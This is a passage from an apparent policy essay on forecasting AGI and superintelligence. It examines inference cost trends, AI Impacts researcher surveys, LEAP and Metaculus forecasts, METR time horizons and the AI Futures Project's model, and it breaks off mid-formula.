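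Costs may not fall the same way under a ban. They fall partly because chips and the software that runs models improve, and partly because suppliers compete on price. But they also fall because companies train new, smaller models that do as well as older, larger ones, and a ban could stop much of that training.

We can roughly estimate what would be left. Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos (2023), in *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, found that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Suppose that better software for running the same models also halved the cost every year, which is only a guess. Together these would cut costs by a factor of

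1.4 × 2 = 2.8 a year

Work that costs $1,000 today would then cost about $46 after three years, compared with about 46 cents at Epoch AI's rate. On these assumptions, existing models would still become much cheaper to run, but most of the recent fall in cost depends on new training. The model treaty would slow even the 2.8-fold annual fall, because it would restrict research into chips and efficient inference.

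A lower price lets people pay for more attempts at each problem, though it does not by itself make a model more capable. Developers can also give a model better tools or write software that splits a large job into steps and checks each one.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed a range of these methods. They found that most improved performance on the relevant tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. A few of the methods involve fine-tuning, which a strict law might count as training, but others leave the model unchanged.

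Some of these tricks probably help less now. In 2023 a programmer could get better answers by telling a model to reason step by step, but developers have since trained models to do this without being asked. Better tools and checking should still help, especially in a business that has barely started using AI, but they are unlikely to make up for every weakness of a frozen model. For instance, a hospital could give an old model a database of new research, but if the model often misreads scans, asking it many times may just produce the same mistake.

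## Surveys of AI researchers

A ban on superintelligence would restrict more of today's work if superintelligence is close. One way to estimate how close it is is to ask AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran large surveys of them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The survey's main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ..." Respondents leave out tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They estimate when machines could do the work, even if nobody uses them for it, and assume that no major disruption interrupts science.

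Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this is a very high bar, because "every task" includes physical ones. A system that did all office work better than people but could not wire a house would not be HLMI. It would still be AGI under several of the definitions in the first section, and it might well be superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill. A system that the bill forbids could therefore arrive years before the survey's date for HLMI.

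### Who answers

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details they could find. They paid participants and sent many reminders, and 2,778 researchers answered, a response rate of 15%.

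A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) doubted that a survey with such a low response rate could give a fair picture. Researchers who don't worry about AI might have ignored the invitation, and they would probably have answered differently.

The replies to Grace's survey are fairly convincing on extinction risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole group. An analysis of 199 other surveys suggests a response rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people.

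These checks are less informative about dates. Someone who expects HLMI in ten years may be more willing to fill in a survey about it than someone who finds the subject silly, and both could think extinction unlikely. AI Impacts measured one bias that makes the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the average rate, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did.

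### Turning answers into a date

In its survey, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two questions about timing. Half give the number of years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Because the assignment is random, the two questions should produce about the same forecast.

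They don't. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

| People who chose the years | | People who chose the probabilities | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. The same gap appeared in earlier surveys. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give the two equal weight.

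To combine the answers, they first turn each person's three points into a smooth curve called a gamma distribution. The curve starts at zero and climbs toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers, the shape and the scale, determine how it climbs. A computer picks the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

Here t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the three times, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the corresponding probabilities, and F(t) is the curve's probability that HLMI arrives within t years. For someone who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits well, reaching 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

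They then average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

average F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] ÷ n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would make no sense, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among those who chose the years, the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, but the median was 20.

The first three surveys gave these dates:

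| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the latter two, which is probably the main reason for the larger shift. AI Impacts also began inviting people from more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

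Oddly, the same researchers' forecasts for particular tasks hardly changed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. On average, the expected date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later.

A small increase in researchers' confidence would be enough to produce the 13-year change, because the forecast probability of HLMI rises slowly. In the 2023 forecast, it goes from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, an average of less than half a percentage point a year. At that rate, 13 years corresponds to about 6 percentage points, and probably somewhat more because the curve is steeper near 2047.

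### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked another group of respondents about "full automation of labor," the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most slightly later.

In 2023, researchers estimated that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years after their estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2022, the estimate for every occupation was 2164. The raw answers for tasks and occupations also differed widely. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that within 20 years machines could do every task, and a 2% chance that they could do every occupation.

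Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. One is that only the HLMI question tells people to assume science continues without major disruption, so those answering about occupations may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. This can't be the whole reason. Suppose that a disaster would make automation impossible. To bring 30% down to 2%, its probability d would have to satisfy

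0.30 × (1 − d) = 0.02, so d ≈ 93%

Few researchers can have thought a disaster that likely within 20 years.

People may also associate occupations with physical work, which robots still do badly, but answers to the preceding question suggest this wasn't the main worry. In that question, AI Impacts asked respondents to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest group of answers, 91, named jobs in computing and mathematics, and another 77 named jobs in science. If respondents had mainly been worried about physical work, we would expect more of them to have named jobs such as electrician or nurse.

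Some respondents may also have considered when employers would replace their workers, despite instructions not to. That could easily add decades to their forecasts.

The explanation I'd expect to matter most to a psychologist is the order of the questions.

People asked about occupations had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time. Picturing a particular job may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

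The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor were more than 60 years apart in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so one unusual sample does not explain the gap. In 2023, the forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. Citing 2116 as the researchers' forecast is almost as justified as citing 2047, but Adamczewski found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI date far more often.

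### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 survey answers. He treated the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and combined the answers. For each year, he also took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
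| Adamczewski's combination | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The choice between mean and median matters because the answers are lopsided. Suppose five researchers put the chance of automation by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. The two high answers raise the mean a lot, but the median would be the same if both had been 6%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

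He also replaced the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. One respondent thought automation was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98%. Correcting such errors barely changes the combined forecast.

Combining the two questions is reasonable if they differ only in wording. But if many respondents took the question about occupations to be asking when employers would use the machines, the combination mixes two different events, and 2073 is not a forecast of either. Instead of giving a single year, Adamczewski suggests saying that researchers think automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

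### How much researchers disagree

Surveys are good at measuring the range of opinion in a field, and AI researchers' opinions on when full automation will arrive vary widely. In Adamczewski's combined results, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. When he looked only at the question about occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%, so an average of 50% would describe hardly anyone's view.

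The researchers don't seem to realize this. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot."

Most AI researchers do not give 2047 as the year they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to arrive. The field does not dismiss the possibility of HLMI arriving soon, since the combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

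A survey can't show that its respondents are good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues say themselves that these are experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill, and the answers give reason for caution. Changing the form of the question moved the date by about 20 years, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved it by about 70. The researchers also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which would be three years after machines could supposedly do every task. (AI has since helped prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, about 24 years ahead of that forecast.)

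Grace defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to guess about AI's dangers whether they regulate it or leave it alone. She thinks the rough guesses of many well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. That is a good reason to run the survey, but not to base a law on its estimate of 2047.

### Are current methods enough?

The treaty drafts described earlier limit the size of training runs, so it matters whether AGI will come from larger runs. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

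If they are right, LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a stronger argument against limits on computing. But their answer doesn't imply that AGI is far away, because someone who gave it could still expect researchers to find the missing method next year. The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach, since a respondent who thought only of larger pre-training runs might answer differently from one who included reinforcement learning, which developers were just beginning to use heavily.

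The AAAI survey also found that 70% opposed halting AGI research until there were full safety and control mechanisms. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers questioned in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may have changed, but a researcher could consistently oppose a halt and favor slowing down.

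### Older surveys and the step to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected a more capable machine by about the same date, so they were more optimistic about progress than the dates suggest.

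Müller and Bostrom's experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports similar expectations among respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, whose median answers gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Half of the respondents thought it unlikely that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion" by rapidly improving itself, while 29% thought it likely.

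The gap between HLMI and superintelligence may be small. A machine that does every task better than human workers already meets most of the definition of superintelligence, and only has to beat the best humans by a wide margin to meet the rest.

Another team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, including some who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 2019 group expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The shift toward earlier dates therefore began before ChatGPT, at least for particular tasks.

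### The newest answers

In 2024, 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues took part in AI Impacts' latest survey. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The subtitle suggests that expected dates moved earlier again. A change in wording is unlikely to be the reason, because AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time.

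Even these answers are about two years old, and many people still rely on older ones. In November 2026, for example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared the opinions of 241 AI models with those of human researchers, using the 2023 survey for the human opinions.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen GPT-4, but even those surveyed in 2024 had not seen GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra or an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Many of them would probably give earlier dates today, particularly since *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts' recent forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys the same panel every month, has more recent answers from the spring of 2026.

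## Forecasting panels and prediction sites

Forecasting panels and prediction sites, unlike surveys of AI researchers, score people's forecasts on questions that can later be marked right or wrong. Some recruit people who have done well on such questions before. Two of them give dates for AGI that look twenty years apart, with 2050 from a panel of experts and 2030 from a website that anyone can join.

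### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be likely to consult. They include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers.

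Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Their track record is therefore mainly in forecasting world affairs, and Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress by more than AI experts did.

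LEAP calls each monthly survey a wave. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts responded: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half were therefore economists or policy researchers, whereas the AI Impacts sample consisted of people who publish AI research. This probably matters less than it seems, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the fields.

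Panelists usually give a range as well as a best guess, and they write down their reasons. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each person's uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between them. For example, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

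Many forecasting questions have answers that anyone can look up. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question about the best score on a set of hard programming problems. Other questions take some work to make checkable. In a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the team explains that it asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next wave.

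The institute asked its panel twice, in mid-2025 and spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals barely changed their answers.

### The AGI question in Wave 8

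Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It used the demanding definition of AGI from the first section, which requires a product on sale to outperform strong professionals in every desk job. The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise if they get better by using AI.

The word "every" is the strictest part of the definition. An AI that outperformed the best lawyers, programmers and accountants but was worse than good psychotherapists would not be AGI, though the Sanders–Casar bill might already forbid it.

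The cost limit, five times the price of human labor, probably adds less delay. Epoch AI estimates that costs have been falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a system that cost 65 times as much as human labor would meet the limit after one year, and one that cost 1,000 times as much would meet it after about two.

Requiring the product to be on sale creates a different problem for anyone using the forecast to judge a ban. A successful ban on superintelligence could keep such a system off the market even if companies knew how to build it. Panelists who expected governments to intervene should therefore have given a later date, or a lower chance that AGI would arrive at all, so the answers do not measure only how far away the technology is.

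They also suggest that the panel does not think AI needs to reach this standard to transform society. On the ten-level scale, the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI's importance would reach at least level 9 by 2040. The same experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. (One figure is an average and the other comes from medians, so the comparison is loose.)

### Why 2050 is not the overall median

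The Forecasting Research Institute summarized the result as a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050." As the first section showed, that median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely, so their forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 rather than 50%.

To find the year when the overall chance reaches 50%, divide by the 80%:

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%

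The overall median is the year by which the experts thought AGI was 62.5% likely, assuming it came before 2100. They gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between, so the median is around 2057.

The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. If their uncertainty has about the same shape as the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

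The adjustment grows quickly as people become more doubtful that AGI will come. Someone who put the chance before 2100 at 60% would not reach 50% overall until the year by which their conditional forecast reached 83%. Someone who put it at 45% would have no overall median this century, though their conditional median could still be 2050.

Multiplying a group's median answers to two questions gives only an approximate result, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%. Assuming it happens, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 90%, 20% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The accurate method is to multiply each expert's two answers first, which gives 45%, 16% and 47.5%, and then take the median, which is 45%.

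### Forecasting what a panel will say

The institute can score forecasts because a majority of panelists decides whether AGI exists, but forecasters then have to predict both when AGI will arrive and when most panelists will agree that it has. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045.

LEAP's first wave had included a similar question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description.

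The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two can differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her average forecast for the panel's vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

This is her best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it did here. If it scored them by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case, even though her opinion about AI would be the same.

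Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. We therefore don't know which question the respondents behind the 23% figure were answering.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid." Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking about the panel. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, and a vote lets the institute score the forecasts. He also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's main findings. Titotal accepted that but recommended also asking people directly what they believe.

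A reader of titotal's post objected to the scenarios themselves. Even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher by the end of 2030, while forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow", because they only had to pick the closest match. But calling that much progress "slow" may have made faster progress seem more normal.

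*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, gave people similar scenarios and asked directly for the probability of each. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the LEAP survey, the average expert expected 72% of the panel to choose one of those two scenarios. The surveys questioned different groups on different dates, so the change in wording may not explain the gap.

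Wave 8's AGI question avoids the worst of this confusion because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree, not the size of the vote. The outcome still depends on the panel's future members, as many of today's experts will not be around to vote in 2099.

The next survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

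### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and could then revise them. For AGI, the organizers asked them when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed.

About 30 of the superforecasters and a dozen or so experts later took a follow-up survey. In the tournament, these superforecasters had given a median chance of 1% that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. These experts' medians had been 3%, about 46% and 86%.

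The superforecasters in Wave 8 gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, nearly double the earlier group's figure for 2050. That suggests superforecasters now expect AGI sooner, though the definition and the judge both changed. The experts' figures hardly differ, at about 46% by 2050 in 2022 and about 40% in 2026. This is weak evidence that experts' views haven't changed, because the 2022 group was tiny and Wave 8's definition may well be harder to meet than Bostrom's.

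### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Forecasters earn points for accuracy. On a question about a date, each person spreads 100% probability over the possible years, including a share for dates beyond the end of the range. Metaculus averages everyone's latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and displays the median of the combined forecast.

The weighting is steep. If the forecasts are numbered from the oldest to the newest, forecast number n gets a weight proportional to

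e^√n

With 1,900 forecasters, the 60 or so who forecast most recently have about half of the total weight. A few dozen people who update their forecasts after an impressive new model comes out can therefore move the date a long way, even if nobody else changes theirs.

The site has two main AGI questions. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posed the harder one. A single AI system has to do all of the following:

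- pass a "2-hour, adversarial Turing test," in which judges who can exchange text, images and audio files with it try hard to expose it as a machine;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first attempt.

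Anthony (2020) posed the easier question, about "weakly general" AI. Again, one system has to meet every condition:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of common sense that involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
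- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

Both questions exclude a bundle of separate specialist programs. The rule, as Matuschak quotes it, requires a system integrated enough to, for example, "explain its reasoning on a Q&A task."

In mid-2026, the median forecast date for general AI was November 8, 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for weakly general AI was September 3, 2027.

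Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 by October 2025. It was April 2033 when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the question on February 26, 2026, and within a few months it was back in 2030.

Most of that last change came from people who had expected a long wait. Between late October 2025 and mid-2026, the date by which Metaculus gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving moved nearly nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036. The date for a 25% chance moved by only about seven months. Forecasters had largely stopped expecting AGI to take until the 2040s, but they had not become much more confident that it would arrive by 2028.

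The Decoder reported in the early 2020s that the forecast date for the weaker question had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. The question was still open after January 2026. This may be partly because somebody has to run the tests. The Loebner contest has ended, and companies train models on so much of the internet that one with fewer than ten SAT exams in its data would be unusual. AI could become extremely capable without anyone bothering to build a system that meets the question's conditions.

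Another site, Manifold, lets people bet play money. Its market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question and gave an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. That year is a mean rather than a median, so a few bets on very late dates make it later. Only 23 people had traded on it. Manifold has also run markets with a looser definition, in which AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can. *Forecasting AGI* describes this definition as more subjective but closer to what people mean by the term.

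### How much of the gap comes from the question?

Metaculus forecasters can give some probability to AGI arriving after the last date on the scale, so their median already accounts for that possibility. The comparable LEAP figure is 2057, not 2050, which puts the two forecasts 27 years apart. The table compares the definitions and includes the 2023 AI Impacts survey for reference.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Physical work? | What else must happen | Median date |
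|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and a video game | No | Someone tests and announces it | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming | Yes, building a model car | Someone tests and announces it | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | Nothing; it only has to be feasible | 2047 |
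| LEAP, superforecasters | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks in every desk job | No | It is on sale at a limited price and most panelists agree | 2047 if before 2100; about 2054 overall |
| LEAP, experts | The same | No | The same | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |

Different definitions explain some of the gap. A system could pass a two-hour conversation test and build a model car without being able to run a legal case for six months. It would meet Metaculus's definition long before it met LEAP's. Metaculus's own forecast is about three years later for its harder question than for its easier one.

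But differing definitions probably don't explain most of the gap between the forecasts. Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, and the median answer in mid-2026 was 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weakly general AI gives January 2030, though only 357 people answered and adding medians is a rough method. A superintelligent system should be able to do desk jobs better than LEAP's definition requires, so these forecasters seem to expect something more capable than LEAP's AGI about 27 years before LEAP's experts expect AGI.

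The wait for a product to go on sale, fall in price and win a panel's vote could explain several of those years, but probably not all 27. The two groups also appear to have different expectations of AI. People choose whether to forecast AGI on Metaculus, and those who expect it soon may be more likely to take part. LEAP's organizers chose experts for their standing, which doesn't guarantee that their dates are accurate. Putting LEAP's question to Metaculus forecasters and the Metaculus questions to LEAP's panel would be the best way to tell how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the groups' expectations.

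## Forecasts built from measured progress

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do and extrapolate the trends. Some who do this expect AGI much sooner than the panels do. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Until 2025, forecasts usually started from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years of life take roughly 10²⁴. Repeating all of animal evolution would take around 10⁴¹. Cotra spread her probabilities over this range, estimated when somebody could afford each amount, and got a median arrival date of about 2050, which she later moved to 2040. Companies have since used more than 10²⁴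 operations to train models that, by most definitions, are not AGI, and forecasters now pay more attention to what the models can do.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known of these measurements. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may need only a few minutes for such a task.

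METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of 4 hours and a b of 1. It would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Somebody who needed it to be right four times out of five could therefore trust it only with jobs of an hour or less.

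METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. An update in early 2026 found a doubling about every 3.5 months among recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a year of growth gives 16 hours at the old rate and 52 hours at the new one.

Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a horizon of 52 hours would be hard to measure, because the longest task in METR's older set takes a person about 30 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

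The kind of task is a bigger problem than the length. A computer can check most of METR's tasks automatically, but employers want more than work that passes automatic checks. A study in *Notes*, METR's list of short research papers, looked at code that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. The models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a model could run a research group for the same number of hours.

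### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Plan A, uses measurements like these in a mathematical model of AI progress. Its best-known forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Dates from two other authors, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, also appear below.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles without anybody buying a chip. The model then goes through these stages:

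1. As effective compute grows, AI does a larger share of the coding at AI companies, so engineers get more done.
2. AI reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
3. AI also gets better at "research taste," the skill of choosing which experiments to run. At the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI.
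4. AI becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, and use it as their definition of AGI.
5. Superintelligence follows.

AI research speeds up because its results make further research faster. Suppose researchers make software twice as efficient, so the same chips can do twice as much research. Ideas also get harder to find, so the next doubling will take more research than the last. If it takes one and a half times as much, it will arrive sooner than the last one did, and progress will accelerate. If it takes three times as much, it will arrive later, and progress will slow unless the company buys more chips.

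To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of how much effective compute one requires. That estimate was first based on time horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, down from three years in his previous forecast. But the AI Futures Project admits that it isn't clear which horizon corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite one does.

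An August update added two other ways to find the answer. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from many AI tests.

Revenue is a rough guide to progress. Todd observes that combined revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total would speed up as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's growth rate changed.

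All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the authors chose many of the inputs by judgment. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but may still have leaned toward what they already believed.

### The uplift forecast, worked through

The simplest version of the August forecast needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially:

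months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

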